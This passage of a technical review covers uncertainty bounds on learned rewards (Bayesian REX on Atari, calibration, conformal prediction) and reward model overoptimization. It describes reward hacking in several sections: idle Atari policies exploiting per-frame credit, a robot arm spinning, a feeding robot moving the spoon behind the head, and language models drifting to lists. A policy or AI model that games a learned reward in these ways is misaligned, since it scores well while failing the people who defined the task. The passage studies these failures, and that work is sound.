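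The failure is more extreme for the delivery robot's operator than for these demonstrators, who were still right most of the time. If the learner treats each of the three runs as a softmax choice among the five outcomes, starts from a uniform prior over directions, and sets β to 1, its 95% posterior bound on the loss of run A is about 0.8, while the true loss is 3.4. With thirty runs in the same proportions, the bound drops to zero, so the learner would report that the operator's worst run can't be improved. With three runs and β = 0.1, the bound rises to about 4.0 and holds, but it rules out almost nothing because no reward allows a loss above 4.1.

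### Which policy is under evaluation

A hit rate also depends on which policies the tester includes. The optimal policy has a loss of zero, so any upper bound on its loss is true. Brown and Niekum tested this dependence by changing the action of each world's optimal policy in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With nine optimal demonstrations, the hit rate fell as the number of changes grew but stayed above 95%. With one optimal demonstration, it fell for every bound except the 0.99 Value-at-Risk.

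The drop is consistent with Bayes' rule. The posterior guarantee covers policies chosen using only the data, because the posterior already accounts for everything in the data. The researchers built these policies from the true reward, so the choice of policy contained information the posterior lacked. A user who evaluates a policy from an unknown source is in the same position and should not assume that an average hit rate applies to that policy.

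### Bayesian REX on Atari games

For each Atari game, Brown, Coleman and colleagues computed bounds for the idle policy and for four checkpoints of increasing skill, saved while training a policy on the true score. They were concerned that many learned rewards give a little credit for every frame, so a policy that survives long without playing could look excellent.

The table gives their results for two games. The last row is a policy trained on the single most probable reward in the posterior.

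| Policy | Beam Rider: mean return | 5% bound | Game score | Breakout: mean return | 5% bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Second checkpoint | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| Third checkpoint | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| Fourth checkpoint | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
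| Trained on most probable reward | – | – | – | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy lasts 99,994 steps, until the emulator stops the game. It has the highest mean return of the five policies, but its bound is far below the others. Some sampled rewards score an uneventful frame as slightly good and others as slightly bad, and this small difference becomes huge when added up over almost 100,000 frames. A user who looked only at the mean would choose the idle policy and miss the risk indicated by its low bound.

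The bounds are less reassuring in Breakout. The idle policy never releases the ball and scores nothing, yet its bound of 1.0 is higher than the first checkpoint's 0.5. The best policy by far, with a score of 401, has the lowest bound. Brown, Coleman and colleagues suggest that this is because the best demonstration scored only 32. No demonstration reached the upper layers of bricks, so the rankings did not rule out a reward under which hitting those bricks is bad. The low bound correctly reflected this uncertainty, but it would have led a cautious user to reject the best policy.

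The length of the idle run also affects the result. The Breakout evaluation used 7,000 steps, but the appendix on ensembles and dropout gives 99,994 for the same policy. The screen hardly changes until the ball is launched, so each extra step should add about the same features. The longer run would then multiply the policy's returns by about 14 and raise its bound to about 14, above all four checkpoints.

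The researchers next added two ranked trajectories, placing one run of the best policy above the 12 original demonstrations and one idle run below them. After they sampled the posterior again, the best policy's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5, so the order was now correct.

In Seaquest, the bound failed completely at first. The idle policy had a bound of 842.5, while no checkpoint's bound exceeded 25.4. All the plausible rewards apparently gave some credit for staying alive, so there was no disagreement among them for the bound to reflect. Adding one ranked 3,000-step segment of idle play lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. The first checkpoint still ranked lowest of the four, but the highest-scoring checkpoint, the fourth, now had a slightly lower bound than the second and third.

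Adding a ranking takes little effort and is clearly useful. It is a weaker test of the bounds, because the researchers then evaluated the same policies they had just ranked. They also had to suspect idling before they could include an idle run. Nobody would have added the Seaquest segment because of the bound itself, since it made the idle policy look safest.

### Run length and the bounds

The bounds correctly ordered the policies in Enduro and Space Invaders, including two trained on learned rewards. But the idle policy had no advantage in episode length in either game. In Enduro it lasted about as long as the weaker checkpoints, and in Space Invaders the aliens killed it after 504 steps, sooner than any other policy.

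Human demonstrations separate length from skill more clearly. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately odd ways. A run spent hiding behind a barrier scored nothing but lasted 938 steps and had a bound of 39.0. A run in which the player shot only some of the aliens scored 315 in 728 steps and had a bound of 25.9. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues cut every run to its first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles had the three highest bounds. In Beam Rider, where the human runs all lasted 1,000 steps, the bounds ranked all four correctly, including one in which the player pretended to play while trying not to hit anything.

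The rule that excludes any reward giving the worst demonstration a negative return may have contributed to the problem. Adding 0.01 to the reward for each step raises the return of a 1,000-step run by 10 and that of a 100,000-step run by 1,000, so a rule that favours positive per-step rewards also favours long runs.

Comparing runs of equal length did not always rank policies correctly. In another Beam Rider test, the researchers compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies. A policy trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a bound of 19.5, while one trained on the learned reward earned 649 points but had a higher bound of 38.1. The bounds did correctly rank the third policy last. It dodged left and right between the enemies' lines of fire and scored almost nothing.

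### A correct order is not a hit rate

None of the Atari results shows whether a 5% bound fails 5% of the time. The fourth Beam Rider checkpoint had a bound of 31.5 and a score of 2,587, but these numbers are on different scales. Brown, Coleman and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, and the features come from a neural network, so a predicted return can't be converted into points. One can check whether a better policy has a higher bound, but not whether 31.5 was too high. Even with a common scale, five games would be too few to distinguish a hit rate of 95% from one of 70%.

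The arbitrary scale also affects the meaning of β, which they set to 1. Doubling all the features has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β, and the network's training doesn't tie the size of the features to a labeller's reliability. Under the average sampled reward in Beam Rider, the second and third checkpoints differ in return by 22.8. Setting β to 1 therefore implies that a labeller would put them in the wrong order about once in 8 billion comparisons. This assumption did no harm in these tests, because the rankings came from the true scores. But the crowd workers who compared Beam Rider videos for the earlier T-REX experiments agreed with the true order only 63% of the time, and with β = 1 the method would treat such labels as almost always correct.

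### Features that the model lacks

The posterior can't represent uncertainty about anything the model has no feature for. Suppose the delivery robot has another option, H, in which it delivers six parcels without a collision but blocks ten doorways by stopping in them. To the user, each blocked doorway is as bad as losing 1 from the return. None of the other outcomes blocks a doorway, and the model has no feature for blocked doorways.

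To the learner, H's feature counts are (6, 0), so its return is 6 cos θ, exactly twice Q's return of 3 cos θ.

| Outcome | Mean return | 5% bound | Probability of beating the other | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3.82 | 0.47 | 100% | 4.8 − 10 = −5.2 |
| Q | 1.91 | 0.24 | 0% | 2.4 |

The learner is certain of the wrong answer. More labels on A, B and C can't correct this, however accurate they are, and neither can more posterior samples. Maximizing the worst case instead of the average doesn't help either, because H is better than Q under every reward except the one that gives deliveries no weight, where they tie.

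Now suppose the model has a feature for blocked doors but no data on it, and the prior on its weight, w₃, is uniform from −1 to 1. H's return is then 6 cos θ + 10w₃. Its 5% bound falls to −5.8 and its 95% quantile rises to 13.5. This interval is almost too wide to be useful, but it contains the true return. The lower bound is only just low enough, since −1 is the lowest weight this prior allows. A cautious user would choose Q, whose 5% bound is still 0.24. A learner that maximizes the mean would still choose H, whose mean return remains 3.82 because w₃ averages zero.

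One comparison between H and Q could expose the missing feature. The user would prefer Q, but no reward in the two-feature model ranks Q above H, so a learner that assumes noise-free labels would detect the contradiction. A Bradley–Terry learner would miss it, treating the label partly as a mistake and partly as evidence that deliveries matter little. Repeated labels would push it towards concluding that the user cares only about collisions.

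A neural network that learns its own features gets no training signal to represent blocked doors if no demonstration includes one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues leave two remedies to future work: adding exploratory trajectories when training the features, and finding ways to detect that a relevant feature is missing.

### Ensembles and dropout on the same games

An appendix to the Bayesian REX paper applies the ensemble and dropout estimators to the same policies. The methods' pass rates on three simple tests are more mixed than one would expect from the theory.

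| Games passed, out of five | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds put the four checkpoints in order of score | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Idle policy's bound is below the best checkpoint's | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Idle policy's bound is below every checkpoint's | 3 | 5 | 2 |

These counts are from before the researchers added any rankings. Bayesian REX did fairly well on all three tests but was best on none. Its one failure on the checkpoints was trivial, a difference of 0.1 between two Seaquest policies with nearly equal scores. Dropout ordered every set of checkpoints correctly, while the ensemble ranked the four Breakout checkpoints in the reverse of their true order.

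The idle runs for Breakout were also much longer in the ensemble and dropout tests than in the Bayesian REX test, so the methods can't be compared fairly on that game. Another weakness of the ensemble's bounds is that the lowest 5% of its 500 scores (100 runs for each of five networks) is only 25 scores, which could all come from one network that gives unusually low scores.

Bayesian REX has the sounder statistical basis if its assumptions about features and labels hold, but these tests don't show that this makes its bounds more reliable.

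### Calibration against preference labels

For language models, researchers can test uncertainty estimates on thousands of held-out comparisons. A reward model is *calibrated* if, for example, among pairs where it gives an answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that answer 80% of the time. A common measure, the expected calibration error, is the average difference between the predicted and actual rates across groups of similar predictions.

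*RewardUQ* compared four methods: ensembles of small networks, ensembles that adjust the language model itself, dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. None was consistently best. At two representative model sizes, all four had calibration errors below 0.1. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. The researchers think greater overconfidence in larger models explains why the combined score for accuracy and confidence improved less and less as model size increased.

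They also measured whether the upper and lower bounds on each probability contained the actual rate, and found errors below 0.01. That is much lower than the error in the predictions themselves, but the measure counts an error only when the lower bound is too high or the upper bound is too low, so an interval from 0% to 100% for every pair would get a perfect score. Judging the bounds also requires knowing how often they are narrow enough to separate two answers, which the combined score takes into account.

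Several features of ordinary training make it hard to interpret how much reward models' scores for the same answer differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten scoring layers trained on the same preference data gave the same answers different scores. Part of this spread can be meaningless, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores changes none of its predictions. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each model's scores centred on zero.

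*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference often become the same label, "this answer is better", and that training on such labels damages calibration. It recommends keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. I think the damage comes mainly from this rounding, since a Bradley–Terry model trained on all 51 votes for one answer and all 49 for the other could learn the right probability.

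Good calibration on labels doesn't guarantee a reliable bound on a policy's average return. The labeller at the depot, who can't see collisions, prefers P to Q 83% of the time at β = 1. A model that predicts 83% is perfectly calibrated to this labeller but wrong about which run is better. *RewardUQ* also evaluates pairs of existing answers and deliberately excludes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test bounds on the average return of a trained policy.

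### Calibration against outcomes

Process reward models offer a stricter test. They score each step of a solution to a problem, such as one in mathematics, by estimating the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. Researchers can check that estimate by having a language model finish the solution many times from the same step and counting how often it gets the right answer.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that uncalibrated process reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success. The overestimates were larger when a weaker language model finished the solution, because the scores don't account for which model is finishing it. Calibration removed most of the bias. The paper's method also beat standard calibration techniques, which did poorly on competition problems unlike those used to fit them.

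*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a similar weakness in methods that adjust a model's scores after training. Three common adjustments, calibrated on a reserved 20% of the data, had limited effect. The paper's Bayesian method lowered the average Brier score to 0.123, from 0.167 for the competing method QR-PRM. Both studies depend on a correct answer that a computer can recognize, and the delivery robot's user has no equivalent.

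### Conformal prediction and extrapolation

Conformal prediction guarantees a hit rate without a prior or a likelihood. Its simplest version works as follows.

1. Set aside n cases whose true values are known.
2. For each case, calculate how wide the model's interval must be to contain the true value.
3. Sort these widths and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
4. Use that width for the next case.

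With 99 reserved cases and α = 0.1, the method takes the 90th smallest width. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the reserved ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable, its required width is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

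*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely built such methods into preference learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does so by training a reward model to predict several quantiles of an answer's rating. It measures each interval's width as the number of neighbouring quantile bands the interval needs, so intervals can be narrow for ordinary answers and wide for unusual ones.

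The basic guarantee is about coverage averaged over all answers. If a tenth of the answers are strange, intervals could miss every one of them and still reach 90% coverage by covering all the rest. Pan, Yang and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual answers, but it requires the predicted quantiles to approach the true ones as data accumulate, which is close to assuming that the model is right. Their proofs also assume that wider intervals contain the narrower ones. This can fail if the ratings have two peaks, as they might when annotators split into opposing groups.

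Pan, Yang and colleagues used each method to select the half of the test answers with the least uncertain predictions, then measured how accurately the model predicted the ratings of those answers. Their method did best on all three datasets. On one of them, the model explained 0.543 of the variation in ratings, compared with 0.527 when the strongest competing methods selected the answers. The intervals therefore help to identify reliable predictions, but accuracy on the selected half does not measure how often the intervals contain the true rating. The tests were also offline, so no policy was being trained. The researchers acknowledge that a severe change in the distribution of answers during training could make the intervals less reliable.

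The exchangeability assumption rules out such changes. Training pushes a policy toward answers with high scores, so its answers stop resembling a random sample from the calibration set. Weighted conformal prediction, one of their baselines, can correct for a shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Setting those weights requires knowing how much more common each kind of case has become, and the method can't correct for a kind of case that is missing from the calibration set.

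Requiring exchangeable runs conflicts with the purpose of learning a reward from a uniformly poor demonstrator, which is to improve on the demonstrations. Suppose the delivery robot's user gave numerical ratings to 99 of the operator's runs, all similar to A, B and C. Conformal prediction could then guarantee a 90% hit rate for the operator's next run. The guarantee would not cover Q, because a policy that improves on every demonstration produces runs that are not exchangeable with them.

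## What happens when a policy is optimized against a learned reward

A learned reward can predict labels accurately and still produce a bad policy. The labels cover only recorded behaviour, while training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. This search favours behaviour that the learned reward overrates, and it moves towards behaviour about which the labels provide little information. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy scores highly on the learned reward but badly on the true one.

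### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible plans and carries out the one with the highest learned score. Each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both come from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, so the scores are right on average before the robot chooses.

The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, and the winning score therefore averages 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.58. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shows how much of that is real. With normal values and errors that both average zero, it reduces to

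expected true value = score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)].

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner is truly worth about 2.29 and the other half of its score is error.

| Plans compared | Winning score | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

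As the robot compares more plans, the winning score overstates the plan's true value by more, but the plan it chooses keeps getting better. Larger scoring errors slow this improvement but don't reverse it. If the errors have a variance of 4, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans scores 7.25 but is worth only 1.45.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the overestimate and the shortfall without assuming anything about the distribution of true values. Suppose the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Then, on average, the winner of K candidates has a score at most √(2v log K) above its true value, and its true value is at most twice that amount below the best candidate's. For the 1,000 plans, these limits are 3.7 and 7.4, while the actual figures are 2.29 and 0.95. The limits are loose, but they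 grow slowly with K.

### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring part of this calculation assumes normally distributed errors, which are very rarely extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the plans' errors instead follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but heavy-tailed. The winning score among 1,000 plans is then typically about 460, and the winner's true value averages less than 0.01. The robot has in effect chosen the plan with the largest error, so it does hardly better than picking at random.

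*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to the average of all options. If errors are light-tailed and true value is unbounded, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

The same problem affects a common safeguard. Engineers often subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. Suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t². Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 2 to the average score and increases the KL divergence by only 0.006. Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in 10¹² to one in 10⁶ also adds about 2, but increases the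 KL divergence by only 0.00001. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 2. When the highest scores are errors, a policy can therefore score much better than the starting policy and stay close to it without being any better. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, and a targeted search for high-scoring nonsense found little to exploit. Using the best text from that search in 1% of answers would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, but it found no sign of catastrophe.

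Light tails don't guarantee a good result if the size of the error depends on the true value. In one of the paper's examples, options worth between −1 and 1 have large errors that average zero, while all others have none. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the middling options, however hard one selects. (The paper says that the winners' expected value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because among the middling options the better ones are still likelier to reach a high score. Either way, it stops rising.)

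### Low average error and high regret

The plans in these examples were given in advance. A policy also chooses which states it visits, so it can seek out those where the reward is wrong. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, using two quantities:

- The *error* is the average difference between learned and true reward over steps drawn from the training data, as a share of the true reward's range.
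- The *regret* is the policy's shortfall from the best return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

A data distribution is called safe, for a given error and regret limit, if every learned reward within that error leads only to policies whose regret is within the limit. It has been proven that a low enough error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed error some realistic data distributions are unsafe.

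To see why, suppose a reward function matches the true reward everywhere except on the steps a given bad policy visits, where it gives the highest reward in the range. If those steps make up a share p of the data, the function's error is at most p, yet the bad policy is optimal under it. If blocking doorways accounts for 0.1% of the recorded steps, a reward function with an error of 0.1% can give blocking doorways the highest reward. Collecting data more evenly doesn't remove the problem in a large environment. If there are more than 1,000 bad policies with no steps in common, at least one must account for less than 0.1% of the steps in any dataset.

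The guarantee depends on covering everything. If each combination of state and action makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means that no single reward can be wrong by more than ε/p. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the policy that is best under the learned reward then loses at most

2ε / [p(1 − γ)]

compared with the best policy, by the same reasoning as in the D-REX bound. For a million equally common combinations and γ = 0.99, limiting the loss to 1 out of a possible 100 requires an error below 5 in a billion. If any combination is missing, p is zero and the formula promises nothing.

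Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes drift from a reference policy. If the reference policy does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, a policy that does it every time has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1,000), or about 6.9. The penalty prevents this only if 6.9 times its weight exceeds the gain in learned reward.

### Accurate rewards and failed robots

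These results concern worst cases, but ordinary training can produce the same mismatch. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated 324 runs by adding various amounts of noise to an expert policy, then labelled all 52,326 pairs of runs by true return. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

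| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

Weak reinforcement learning can't explain the failures, because in every task the policy optimized against the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the good policy did. In the feeding task, the scores were 277 and 124.

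The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training runs, high angular velocity correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This did no harm on the recorded runs, but spinning produced velocities far beyond the recorded ones, so even the small weight produced a large score. The feeding robot learned to reduce the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value. The two are equal while the spoon is in front of the face, where nearly all the recorded runs took place. The signed distance keeps falling as the spoon goes behind the head, so the robot moved it there.

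The first failure involves a *distractor feature*, which correlates with the true reward in the data but has no effect on it. Removing the distractors greatly improved the reaching policy but didn't help with feeding, because the distance to the mouth does affect the true reward and the network had learned the wrong relationship between them. A missing feature was just as damaging. When the reward network's inputs left out what happened to the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited inputs.

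Test accuracy was a poor predictor of policy performance throughout. As the number of labels for the reaching task grew from 780 to 52,326, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. When a simulated labeller made mistakes on fewer than 3% of pairs, test accuracy stayed high but the policies became much worse. The approach worked better on the HalfCheetah running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward no longer scored the bad policy higher, and Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall on the largest one to the reinforcement learning.

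### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues used language models to measure how performance changes as optimization continues. In place of human judgement, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

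The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimization*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best of n answers: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the second, it returns to that level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

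Independent normal errors can't produce a falling curve, as the example of the 1,000 plans showed. Gao and colleagues suspect that the curve falls mainly because optimization moves the policy outside the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly attribute the fall to dependence between error and true value, because the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

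Larger proxies and more labels both delayed the fall, but proxies with fewer than about 2,000 labels barely beat chance. A larger language model did not overoptimize more. Penalizing KL divergence stopped training earlier without giving a better gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Their labels were also noise-free, and a gold model can't reveal errors it shares with its proxies.

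Later work found the same pattern in *direct alignment* methods, which fit a policy to preference labels without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also describes their results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. It is less clear how the curves depend on the number of labels. Gao and colleagues varied that number but found no clean law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

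### Why ensemble members share errors

If one reward model overrates an answer, several others might not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in Gao and colleagues' setting with ensembles of five models. Each answer's score was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

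Neither rule led to overoptimization when used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, even with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with single models on the noisy labels, and 30% higher on clean ones. Reinforcement learning still overoptimized somewhat, but adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented this. A single model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

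Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared a pretrained language model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarization task, they picked the best of up to 64 summaries and measured how often it beat the original policy's summary. It won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble.

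Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and dropped their numbers. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members' scores tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad answers, but may all extrapolate in the same way far from the data. The members learned from the same labels, so if lists are slightly more common among preferred answers, each member can learn to reward lists.

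Afrin and Shihab show how little averaging then achieves. If J members have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the ensemble's error is

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

For the 1,000 plans, five members with independent errors would raise the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.96. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the value rises only to 2.39, and even an unlimited number of members would raise it only to 2.42. Disagreement is also a misleading warning sign, because it can fall as the ensemble becomes less reliable. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 cuts the expected disagreement among five members from 0.80 to 0.16, while the variance of their average error grows from 0.20 to 0.84.

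Analyzing an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members fully share. If every member overrates lists by the same amount, the scores are identical to those accurate members would give if lists really were that good. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting such an error takes an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. A closely related judge is a weak substitute for an outside measure. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a larger evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensembles missed some reward hacking that a separately trained language model detected.

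### When every good policy is unfamiliar

Tien and colleagues' learned rewards failed even though the training data included runs by an expert. When the demonstrations are uniformly poor, the data contain no good behaviour, so every good policy must act in ways the demonstrations don't cover, as do many terrible ones. A safeguard that discourages unfamiliar behaviour therefore also discourages the improvement the learner was meant to find.

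The delivery robot shows how sharp this conflict can be. Its learned reward, fitted to the ranking of A, B and C, points 45 degrees below the delivery axis. Suppose its starting policy imitates the operator, producing A, B and C about equally often and Q once in 1,000 runs. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(learned return / penalty weight) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The last column adds outcome H, which the starting policy also produces once in 1,000 runs. H delivers six parcels but blocks ten doorways, which the reward has no feature for.

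| Penalty weight | Share of runs ending in Q, without H | Average true return, without H | Average true return, with H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.53 | −4.66 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 2.26 | −5.20 |

If H is impossible, a weak penalty is best, and a strong one leaves the robot driving much like its operator. But a weak penalty is disastrous if H is possible, and the learner can't distinguish the two cases. No penalty strength makes Q common when H is possible, because Q and H start out equally rare and H has the higher learned return.

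A drift penalty also does not depend on the labels. If the starting policy produces P and Q equally rarely, the penalty is the same for both, although the ranking guarantees an improvement over every demonstration only for Q. Pessimism, which scores each policy by the worst plausible reward, does use the labels, and in the earlier calculation it penalized P about 2.5 times as heavily as Q. But under pessimism the robot keeps driving like C, for a true return of 0.4 instead of 2.4, until the labels are informative enough. Pessimism also gives no protection against H.

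Tien and colleagues tried penalizing unfamiliar behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell recorded steps from new ones, then reduced the learned reward by the classifier's estimate of how far the policy had drifted from the recorded steps. The policies got worse, apparently because they learned to exploit the classifier's errors too. The classifier stayed fixed throughout, so one that kept learning might have been harder to exploit.

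### New labels for new behaviour

The most direct remedy is to show people what the new policy does and ask them to judge it. Christiano and colleagues did this with their simulated robots, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the same loop for language models. Each round moves the support of the data towards the policy's current behaviour.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If k rounds of labelling divide the distance d evenly, the final gold score rises by

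β d log k.

Ten rounds add 2.3βd, and 100 rounds add twice that. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. They also don't expect the error from random noise to shrink, because new labels are as noisy as the old ones.

Fresh labels help only if the policy tries something worth labelling. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* warns that a policy which gives the best action a very small probability may never sample it. If the delivery robot produces Q once in 1,000 runs, labelling 100 runs gives less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Encouraging the robot to explore would make both Q and H more likely. Someone has to watch the robot block ten doorways before they can label that behaviour as bad, and this is more acceptable in a simulator than in a hospital corridor.

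Tien and colleagues tested the loop in simulation. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and continued training the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. Adding labels on the policy's own behaviour was not enough in this experiment, but the experiment was preliminary and trained only briefly in each round, so it doesn't show that the loop fails in general. New labels also repeat any mistake that the labellers share, such as the depot labeller's preference for P over Q.

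Another option is to reuse the old labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is likely to produce. The method needs no new labels or samples, and it clearly outperformed standard training on summarization and chatbot data. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls labels on other policies' behaviour a major bottleneck and suggests looking for ways to convert them into labels that fit the current policy. Reweighting can make a rare example count for more, but it cannot add missing examples, and the delivery robot's three runs contain nothing like Q or H.

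## Whether preference data can justify trust in a policy

Suppose the delivery robot now produces Q on every test run. Its learned reward is high, and people who watch the runs prefer them to the operator's. The user must decide whether to let it work unsupervised. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The labels track what the user wants.
2. The learned evaluator, meaning the reward model or posterior fitted to the labels, remains accurate on the policy's own behaviour.
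3. The evaluator's stated uncertainty is calibrated on that behaviour.
4. Nobody trained or selected the policy against that same evaluator.
5. The tests resemble the conditions in which the robot will work.

If all five premises hold, a high score with a narrow interval is good evidence that the policy is good. If one fails, the policy may still be good, but the score doesn't show it. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only 59% sure that all five hold.

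### What would establish each premise

Agreement between labellers can't establish the first premise, because the labellers may share a mistake, as those at the depot did. A better check uses something other than their opinions, such as the robot's bumper log, complaints from people in the corridors, or a second judgement of some runs, made by people who can see everything.

An evaluator can be accurate on recorded runs and fail on the policy trained against it, as Tien and colleagues found with their robot arms. The most relevant test uses runs by the finished policy. People can compare these runs with one another and with the old policy's runs, and the designer can count how often the evaluator predicts their choices. Further training changes the policy's behaviour, so the designer has to repeat the test.

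Most calibration studies use existing pairs of answers, on which calibration is fairly good. To check calibration on a new policy, the designer has to state predictions in advance and count how often they come true. New labels are enough to check a predicted preference rate, but checking a bound on return requires measuring the return itself. That may become possible later, when the user has counted the parcels and paid for the repairs.

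Training against a learned reward breaks the fourth premise by design, and the winning policy's score then tends to overstate its quality. The designer can fix this by reserving an evaluator not used in training, ideally a group of people who labelled none of the training data. But if the designer uses that evaluator to choose among 1,000 policies, the winner's score will be inflated too.

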